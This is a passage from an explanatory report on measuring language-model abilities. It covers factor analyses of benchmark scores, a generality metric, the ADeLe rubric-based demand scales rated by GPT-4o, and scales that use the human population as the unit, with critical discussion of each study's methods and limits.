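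Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable values). An ordinary factor analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 kinds of puzzle gave one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, and size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. Kearns then let size influence the factors directly and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. This analysis gave three factors instead of a single dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

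In the thesis's version with the curve but without size, the three main factors account for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. The new factors all increase with size, and the method allows them to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as g is above the broad abilities in people.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
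|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić, with Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, 66%, and one smaller factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Standard benchmarks | Principal components | First component, nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | First component, about half |
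| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | One dominant factor (72% of shared variance), or three, depending on the curve |

### Abilities that produce no factor

All of these methods rely on differences between systems. If every system has an ability to the same degree, or none has it, test scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. Nearly every healthy adult can recognise a familiar face, so a pass-or-fail test of this would contribute almost nothing to a factor analysis of healthy adults. The ability is still real, and a brain injury can destroy it.

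In factor analyses of language models, tests drop out when they are too hard or too easy. Ilić began with 60 tests and discarded 38 because too many models did no better than guessing. If those tests measured an ability that the models of 2023 lacked, it could not appear as a factor. Krakauer notes that a benchmark also becomes useless for factor analysis once the leading models all approach full marks. The same ability could therefore be invisible while no model has it, appear as a factor while some do, and disappear again when all of them have it.

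Factors therefore depend more strongly on the population tested than the Epoch Capabilities Index does. New models can shift values on the index, but in a factor analysis they can change which abilities emerge. For example, fluent English would hardly count as a separate ability in a sample of this year's leading models, but it might well become the largest factor if the sample also included chess programs and warehouse robots.

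The mix of old and new models also affects the correlations. Suppose that four old models score 20 or 30 on each of two tests and four new models score 70 or 80, with every combination of scores appearing once in each group. The two tests are uncorrelated within each group, but across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, so the first component accounts for 98 per cent of the variance. This "general factor" reflects only that the new models are better at both tests. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period with few data points will show higher correlations for this reason.

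Krakauer tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from progress over time. In the main analysis, which covered the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time, it still explained 77 per cent. Progress therefore accounts for only part of the general factor, because models that were good for their date on one benchmark also tended to be good for their date on the others.

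The same paper argues that the general factor has been weakening. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies stopped simply building larger models and began to train for reasoning, coding and tool use. That may be right, but seven models are a very small sample. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and models clustered near the top of a test differ less in ability, so chance affects their order more. Only four models released after September 2024 had enough scores, which is too few for parallel analysis. In the larger samples, parallel analysis never confirmed another factor.

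Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and examined the correlations that remained. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, which the paper interprets as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average. Without the general factor, each remaining score measures how far a model is above or below its own overall level, and these deviations have to roughly cancel out. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) were still correlated at 0.59, and school word problems and writing code at 0.53. This is some evidence of two narrower abilities, though again from only 19 models.

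### Relatives in the sample

Statistical tests usually assume that the cases are independent, as they roughly are when psychologists test unrelated people. But many language models are related. A company releases the same design in several sizes, and other developers adapt those models by the thousand with a little extra training. A leaderboard with a hundred adaptations of one model therefore provides far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If the original model happened to be good at both law and poetry, the two abilities will look related across the leaderboard.

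Kearns goes further and doubts whether language models form a population. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the available models change far faster than human abilities do. We may therefore learn little about next year's models from a sample of today's.

One remedy is to remove near-duplicate models, as Ilić and Gignac did. Another is to account for model families in the statistics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates four abilities for each model family and measures how they correlate. The ability tied to a set of difficult puzzles still had correlations above 0.5 with those tied to mathematics and common sense. The tendency of abilities to correlate is therefore not just the result of counting the same model many times.

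Maimon and colleagues tested their eight factors by removing a random 30 per cent of the models and repeating the analysis. The factors barely changed, so no small group of models is responsible for the result. The test doesn't establish whether a different kind of model would produce the same factors, because removing models at random leaves most families in place. The 60 models came from 24 families, and all were language models trained to follow instructions.

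### Good predictions from an unexplained factor

Most of these objections matter little to someone who only wants predictions. If models that do well on a few tests nearly always do well on the rest, for whatever reason, a buyer can do much less testing. Maimon and colleagues used 12 of their tasks to estimate a model's scores on all 44. When they tried this on 20 models they had left out of the analysis, only one had an unusually large error. Ruan and colleagues used simpler benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

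The general factor doesn't account for all of these successes. In the GPT-4 case, programming ability mattered most. Kearns compared three ways of predicting the best scores on a puzzle that the analysis had not used. The average squared error was 3.56 using only a model's size, 1.47 using five principal components, and 1.16 using the thesis's own five factors. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. But size predicted much worse than the components did, when it should have predicted about as well if scores reflected only size.

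Using more factors doesn't always improve prediction. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The average of a model's eight skill scores correlated with its Arena rating at 0.73 across 13 models. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86. The skill scores may still explain why two models with similar ratings suit different jobs.

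Prediction becomes riskier when developers change how they train models. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and benchmark scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Thomson's theory of human intelligence is partly similar to the contingent world, since it also explains a general factor by many separate abilities.

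Both worlds would produce much the same table of scores, but in the contingent world the general factor would fail as soon as a developer stopped spending on mathematics. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for that world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Analysing existing scores can't replace a more direct test, which would be to train a model on one kind of task and see whether unrelated scores rise.

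### A strong general factor and uneven abilities

Language models can show a dominant general factor and still be much better at some tasks than others, because correlations ignore the average score on each test. Suppose that five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a task in words, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on the same task in pictures. The correlation is 1 and one factor explains all the variation in scores, even though every model scores 40 points lower with pictures.

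In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found both patterns. Their factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks gave a single general factor. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. In another, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The third, Raven's matrices, is a set of pattern puzzles.

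The best models matched or beat people on the text versions, but models generally did worse with pictures. In the token search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when a written description was added, although the description contained no new information. In the pattern puzzles, people did better with pictures. They averaged 81 per cent on the picture version, according to an earlier study, and only about 43 per cent on a version made of letters and symbols. The human samples for the new tests had only 9 to 11 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

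The general factor shows that roughly the same models do best on most tests, which helps a buyer choose between them. But the picture results show that a whole generation of models can share a weakness, so a buyer who needs a model to read diagrams has to look at the scores themselves. Calling a profile uneven also requires a way to compare difficulty across tasks. The models seem oddly weak at picture puzzles because people find those easier than letter puzzles. If the models were the standard, people would seem oddly weak at letter puzzles.

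### Generality without a population

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of how evenly a single system performs across kinds of task. No system with limited resources can succeed at everything, so they define a general system as one that succeeds at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. A specialist fails some easy tasks and passes some very hard ones.

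The calculation uses the system's characteristic curve, written ψ(h), where h is difficulty:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √( 2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − capability² )

generality = 1 / spread

The capability is simply the area under the curve. The spread measures how gradually the curve falls. The three systems below have the same capability on a scale that starts at 0:

| System | Results | Capability | Spread | Generality |
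|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every task up to level 3, none above | 3 | 0 | Unlimited |
| B | Every task up to level 2, half from 2 to 4, none above | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Half of the tasks at every level up to 6, none above | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |

System C solves the hardest tasks, but A is the most general because it never fails a task that is easier than one it can solve. Testing a fourth system wouldn't change these values. That is the main advantage over a general factor, which describes a population and can't exist for one system alone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality don't always go together, since some very specialised agents showed high capability.

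The result has the same weaknesses as the difficulty scale. A calculator will look like an extreme specialist if the scale is based on human effort, and the measure will still depend on a population if the scale is based on other systems' failures. The measure works best where difficulty can be derived from a theory of the task, as in the C-test.

Generality also doesn't show which abilities a system has. System C's curve would be the same whether it solved every problem in words and none in pictures, or passed and failed at random in both. The measure therefore doesn't depend on a population, but it lacks the separate scores that a factorial measure is supposed to provide.

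## Abilities fixed in advance and scored by rubric

A tester who chooses the abilities before looking at any results can get separate scores without a population of systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, with Hernández-Orallo as last author, did this with language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They rated thousands of test items for how much each one requires of 18 abilities, then looked for the level at which a model begins to fail. They call the rated items ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a name that now also covers the method.

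### The 18 demands

Zhou and colleagues started from an earlier list of 14 capabilities, which drew on research into people, other animals and AI. They kept the seven that apply to text and divided some of them to get 11 cognitive demands. They then added five kinds of knowledge and two "extraneous" demands, which make an item harder without requiring more thought or learning.

Two demands count as different if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two abilities are correlated in today's models. The list can therefore include abilities that factor analysis would miss. Zhou and colleagues point out that reasoning scales might have been uninformative about the models that dominated until 2024, but became informative once developers trained models to reason at length. The list still depends on humans, because Zhou and colleagues accept only abilities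 that people can understand.

The table lists the 18 demands, with definitions condensed from the preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). The last three columns show each demand's level for three items: a question about a population, one about a Baron Todd, and a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Demand | What the item requires | Population | Baron Todd | Man of 58 |
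|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular details in the material | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what doesn't | 2 | 2 | 2 |
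| Critical thinking | Monitoring and directing one's own reasoning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding spatial relations and physical interactions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
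| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people learn from daily life | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic, computing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology, art | 0 | 0 | 0 |
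| Atypicality | Coping with an unusual item | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | Doing a large amount of work | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows are the extraneous demands. A model may remember the answer to a common question from its training, so atypicality measures how unlikely this is. Volume covers the difficulty that comes only from an item's length. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, it is much harder than one addition, but the arithmetic is no more advanced.

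A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75 for an ordinary four-option question. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a property of the question format rather than a demand, so models get no ability score for it.

Each demand has a written rubric that describes every level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reprints some of the examples for spatio-physical reasoning. Copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5. For most kinds of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues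 also tie the levels to the fraction of people who could solve an item, so that level 4 should be similarly difficult on every scale.

### GPT-4o as the rater

The battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Rating each item on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, far too many for people to make, so OpenAI's GPT-4o made them. It read one item and one rubric at a time and reasoned in writing before giving a level.

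To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items per demand, with three of them rating each item. They first worked independently, then met to discuss every item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected from random rating. The index is 1 when raters agree exactly, and 0.83 means that the variance is 17 per cent of the random level. Agreement among the humans before their meeting averaged 0.83. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across individual demands.

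The agreement is good, but the raters had worked on the project, so it is better evidence that the rubrics are usable than that strangers would apply them in the same way. Even these raters sometimes misread terms, lacked the knowledge to judge a hard item, or could not explain their ratings afterwards. They suspected that tiredness contributed, since rating 50 items on one rubric took 30 to 60 minutes.

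GPT-4o also made some odd judgements. In one example from Zhou and colleagues' supplement, it rated a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of the applied sciences, though the human consensus was that the question needed no such knowledge.

The results don't depend on GPT-4o alone. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed somewhat less well (0.74). When Zhou and colleagues changed the order of the options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92.

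### From rated items to an ability score

Most items are hard in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to isolate one ability. Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations, so no battery could include them all. Items that make only one demand would be ideal, but they are rare. Zhou and colleagues settled on a compromise:

1. The model answers every item, and other AI models mark the answers.
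2. To study one demand at, say, level 3, the analyst takes the items at level 3 on that demand and discards any that reach level 4 or 5 on another.
3. The analyst works out the share of the remaining items that the model got right, and does the same for every other level.
4. A computer fits a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The fit includes an artificial point, which assumes that every model scores zero at level 20.
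5. The area under the curve, from level 0 upwards, is the model's ability.

Under the rule in step 2, the medical question in the table counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5, even though it also needs level 4 in the natural sciences. The question about Baron Todd counts at level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, because these three demands tie for its highest level. The population question counts only towards identifying relevant information.

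An ability of 4 should mean that the model solves half of the items at level 4. The area under the curve is close to this 50 per cent point when the model solves nearly all items at level 0, but otherwise it can be misleading. Suppose a weak model solves 50 per cent of items at level 0, 27 per cent at level 2 and 12 per cent at level 4. The area under its curve is about 1.4, although the model never solves more than half of the items at any level. Zhou and colleagues chose the area partly because it can't be negative.

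They illustrate the method with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and knowledge of the natural sciences. This knowledge was the highest demand, or tied for highest, in 3,785 of the 16,108 items. The model solved 62 per cent of them, and its ability was 4.3. The sample included 699 items at level 5. If a tester copied each of those 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, because nearly the whole test would consist of very hard items. But its success rate at each level would be the same, so the curve would not move and its ability would still be 4.3.

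This is a clear advantage over a benchmark average, but the example covers only changes in the number of items at each level, not changes in what those items are like.

### What the profiles of 15 models show

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage-002, which got 10 per cent of the battery right, to o1, which got 84 per cent. Five were Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The last four were small models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o1-mini are "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

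Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size and were lower for small and distilled models. The reasoning models did clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, less predictably, at mind modelling and social cognition. The distilled models showed these gains even at 7 billion parameters. Distillation thus seems to pass on ways of reasoning more easily than knowledge, plausibly because a small model has less room to store facts.

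However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Zhou and colleagues also asked the ordinary models to reason step by step, but limited them to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the reasoning models could use 16,384. An ordinary model may have failed some long problems because it ran out of tokens. The distilled models also started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the 15 models don't include a Qwen model without the distillation, so some of the differences between the distilled models and the Llama models may come from the original Qwen models.

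Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second largest on nearly every ability. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from size. Ability scores have no fixed maximum, so their flattening is better evidence of diminishing returns than a flattening of percentage scores would be. However, each family provides only one such comparison.

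A profile can also explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in conceptualisation. A typical item from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, requires levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model solves 90.5 per cent of them. The hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, requires about level 4 on all three scales and sometimes level 5, and the model solves 13.3 per cent of those problems.

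The direction is right, but the second figure is much lower than the abilities suggest. Each ability is above 4, so the model should solve more than half of the level 4 items on any one scale. The second figure is probably lower because an olympiad problem makes several such demands at once, and failing any of them loses the mark. A standard S-shaped curve implies that the model's chances on the three scales are 62, 57 and 55 per cent. If these were independent, its chance of meeting all three demands would be about 20 per cent.

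### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues also used the demand levels to predict whether a model would answer a particular item correctly. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest received an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, but not its text, and estimated the model's probability of answering correctly.

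They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One was another random forest, given the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained further for this task. Training the Llama predictors took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the demand-based forest took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o needed to rate the items.

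AUROC and calibration error measure how good such predictions are. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives a group of items a 70 per cent chance of success, the model should solve about 70 per cent of them.

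A predictor needs to do well on both calibration and AUROC. GPT-4o solved 71 per cent of the battery, so a predictor that gave every item a 71 per cent chance of being solved would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it would give easy and hard items the same chance.

The table gives average AUROC over the 15 models, with stronger models counting for more. "Familiar tasks" means new items from tasks in the predictor's training data. For the other two columns, Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of training.

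| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text, with a further-trained Llama model | About 0.84 | 0.79 | Lower |
| The text, with word embeddings | Lower | 0.74 | Lower |
| The six most informative dimensions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
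| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions based on the demand levels are as good as those of the best text-based predictor on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. They are also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, against 4 for the further-trained Llama model. Their error rises to 2 points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. This is a strong result for 19 numbers that people can read and understand. Text-based predictors may do worse on unfamiliar tasks because they can learn quirks of wording that help only within one benchmark.

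The lower rows show that the full list of 18 isn't necessary for predicting success on benchmarks like these. Asking GPT-4o a single question, roughly "how difficult is this?", gives an AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks, only 0.05 less than the whole set of rubrics. Six dimensions do almost as well on those benchmarks as all 19. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful dimensions differ between model families, so a list shortened to suit one set of models and tests may fail on another. They also want to explain failures, and a single difficulty rating can't show what a model lacks.

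The random forests did not use the ability scores, so their predictions test only the demand levels. Zhou and colleagues tested the ability scores separately. For each demand, they calculated a chance of success from the difference between the model's ability and the item's level, then combined these chances using an average that gives extra weight to low values. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 11 percentage points. An ability profile therefore helps predict which items a model will get right, but much less reliably than a predictor trained on the model's own results.

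The ADeLe Team, writing for Microsoft, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88 per cent on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The figure may come from the paper's AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.882 does not mean that 88 per cent of the predictions were right, and the average on new benchmarks is considerably lower.

### How independent the scores are

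Zhou and colleagues call their scores "non-populational", meaning that a model's score doesn't depend on any other system. This is true in that each model's curves use only its own answers. Adding a sixteenth model wouldn't change the other 15 profiles, whereas it could change existing scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index or a factor analysis. But other systems and the designers' choices still affect Zhou and colleagues' scores indirectly.

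The most obvious influence on the ability scores is the rater. GPT-4o assigned the levels, and a different model would assign somewhat different ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the average AUROC on familiar tasks hardly changed, but that doesn't show whether the ability scores would also stay the same. If a stricter rater put every item one level lower, a random forest could predict just as well, while every ability would fall by about one level. To keep scores comparable over time, testers would have to keep using the same rater or measure how a new one differs.

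AI models also influenced which items went into the battery. Zhou and colleagues discarded any benchmark on which leading models such as GPT-4 scored more than 75 per cent overall, and later removed items that GPT-4o rated as badly flawed. The 75 per cent cutoff can distort comparisons. Suppose two models would each solve half of all possible logic items at level 4, but not the same half. If testers keep only benchmarks that the first model finds hard, the first model will get a lower ability score than the second, although neither is better at logic. The distortion may be small here, since the battery still contains easy material, including a date-arithmetic benchmark, one of the 20, on which GPT-4o scored 98.9 per cent.

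Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that, because of how they select items, the results also depend on which demands occur together in the battery. For example, a model might solve 80 per cent of the items that need level 4 in logic and little else, but 30 per cent of those that also need level 4 in the natural sciences. If the battery has equal numbers of both, the model's success rate at level 4 in logic will be 55 per cent, and its measured ability in logic would be above 4. If nine in ten items are of the mixed kind, the same model's success rate will be 35 per cent, and its measured ability would probably be below 4.

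The artificial point at level 20 carries half of the total weight in the fit and affects strong models most. It hardly matters for a model whose success drops steeply between levels 2 and 5, because the curve would reach zero well before level 20 anyway. If a model instead solves 80 per cent of the items at each of those levels, its results don't show where it would start to fail, so its score mostly reflects the designers' assumption. A least-squares fit with the point at level 20 gives such a model an ability of a little over 8, and moving the point to level 12 lowers this to about 6.5.

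Some of the highest levels also have very few items. For verbal expression, only one item at level 5 passed the selection rule, compared with 13 for mind modelling and 1,390 for knowledge of the applied sciences. Zhou and colleagues say the scales will need levels above 5 and more items at the highest levels. They expect these additions to barely change older models' scores, because those models would fail nearly all the new items. The strongest models' scores could change a lot, because actual results would replace the extrapolation.

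### Newer models, criticism and agents

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used ADeLe scores for 21 models to track progress over time. It found that the best available models had improved at a fairly steady rate on nearly every group of abilities, and at least one model had passed level 5 on each group. On the volume scale, each additional level corresponds to roughly ten times as much working time for a competent person, so steady improvement means exponential growth in task length. The Lab notes that METR's time horizons show the same pattern.

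This reuses the scores rather than independently replicating them, because the profiles came from the original paper and its authors' later experiments. The Lab also warns that scores above 5 are less robust. The battery has no harder questions, so these scores reflect how reliably a model answers questions well within its limits. None of the 21 models is an Anthropic Claude model.

The Lab illustrates its main criticism with a model that has an ability of 6 in the formal sciences but only 1 in the natural sciences. The model fails a question that needs level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second, almost certainly because it lacks the knowledge of natural science. Yet the method counts the failure only against its score for the formal sciences, because the question demands a higher level there. The method could therefore underrate a very uneven model's strong abilities and overrate its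 weak ones. This matters because testers use factorial measures to find uneven abilities.

The Lab adds that one ability can sometimes replace another. Working out the distance between two villages from several documents takes attention and geometry, but a model that can recall the distance needs neither. A rubric gives the question one set of levels, as though every system had to solve it in the same way.

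Substitution becomes a larger problem with agents, which can use tools and act over many steps. A question that requires graduate-level knowledge from a model working alone may mainly require good searching from one with internet access. Zhou and colleagues designed the first version for text alone, without navigation, images or robotics, and they expect open-ended agent tasks to need better automatic marking. The ADeLe Team says the method can extend to systems that handle images or control a body. That would require researchers to write new rubrics and decide whether an item's levels should describe the task alone or the task together with the tools the system may use.

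## Scales that use humans as the unit

GPT-4o assigns an ADeLe level from a rubric, without results from anyone attempting the item, but the level is still an estimate of how many people could solve it. Humans serve only as the unit of measurement here, which is one of the five roles they can play in a test.

### One solver in a crowd

Zhou and colleagues define the levels by imagining random groups of people. An item's level is the lowest l at which at least 95 per cent of groups of 10^l people would contain someone who solves it. (Their preprint has "highest" instead of "lowest", which must be a slip, since a larger group is always more likely to contain a solver.)

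For level 3, the groups have 1,000 people. If a fraction p of all people can solve the item, the chance that everyone in the group fails is (1 − p)^1000. At the edge of level 3, this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

About 0.3 per cent of people, or 3 in 1,000, can solve such an item. If only 1 in 1,000 could, just 63 per cent of the groups would contain a solver, which is too few. The same calculation gives 26 per cent of people at level 1, 3 per cent at level 2 and 0.003 per cent at level 5.

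The preprint also gives a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1), which puts level 3 at 1 per cent instead. Zhou and colleagues based this version on how many people reach each stage of schooling. About a tenth as many people seemed to solve questions at each level of their knowledge scales as at the level below, and the researchers extended this pattern to the other scales. They did not check it against human results, so nobody knew whether 997 people in 1,000 would really fail a level 3 item in, say, attention.

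### From five samples to the world population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) say they don't object to comparing machines with people, only to doing it with a single average from a convenience sample. The group includes several of ADeLe's creators, among them Hernández-Orallo, who had asked in 2000 for tests without a human reference.

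They started from five collections of questions with known human success rates, and used only questions that need no picture:

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, a school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, a school survey | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
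| ICAR, a set of public-domain ability tests | Mainly students, about three-quarters of the original sample in the United States | 25 on letter and number series and verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 on sums, anagrams, geography, science and editing information |

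The groups of people who took these tests don't resemble humanity as a whole, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. They described the test-takers to each model, gave it the question and the group's success rate, and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world in 2025 would answer correctly, allowing for age, health, access to education, forgetting and other factors. They used five models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3) and asked each question in 27 wordings to check that the phrasing didn't matter.

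A formula then turns the estimated success rate p into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

The base, B, sets how many times rarer solvers become with each level. In one PISA question, 19 per cent of pupils correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, using a formula that linked the two. With a base of 10, that puts the question at level 0.7. If a language model judged that only 8 per cent of the world's population would succeed, the question would move up to level 1.1.

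Everyone can solve an item at level 0, so the scale has a true zero. The proportion of people who can solve an item at level 3 is 0.1 per cent under the formula, 0.3 per cent under the 95 per cent rule and 1 per cent under the rule of thumb. Levels from the two papers can therefore differ by up to one level because of the definitions alone.

"Everyone" here includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the human level easier for a machine to reach than if the sample were healthy, educated adults. They argue that the choice matters little because the population only sets the scale, and a tester can then place any group on it, such as nurses or 15-year-olds.

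### Checking a language model's guesses about people

No one has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the estimates for the world population cannot be checked against real results. Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem with known answers. They gave a model the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the success rate of the whole sample.

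For two of the tests, the paper also shows how well one would do with no language model at all, by simply assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup:

| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, subgroup's own rate | Correlation, language models | Correlation, subgroup's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | – | 0.76–0.83 | – |
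| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS their average error was no lower than that from assuming nothing changes, and they ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately. The comparison isn't exact, because the last column averages over separate countries, but it gives no reason to think the models added anything. Even the ICAR result is for an easy case, since each subgroup was part of the sample the model had to estimate.

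The failures also follow a pattern. Romero and colleagues divided the TIMSS countries into two clusters. In one, which included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the models' estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than chance. They present this as evidence that the method degrades as cultural distance grows, rather than being "randomly brittle". They may be right, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method works worst for most of the population it is supposed to estimate.

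The five models also gave different estimates for humanity as a whole. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the other models' estimates by at least about 34 points on average.

Such differences matter less for easy questions than they seem to. If two models estimate 50 and 16 per cent, the levels are 0.3 and 0.8, half a level apart. Even a small error is serious when the question is hard. An error of 3 points, the best average in the table, would turn a true rate of 0.1 per cent into 3.1 per cent and reduce a level 3 item to level 1.5. Average errors in percentage points, measured mostly on questions that many people can solve, are therefore weak evidence of accuracy at the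 upper levels.

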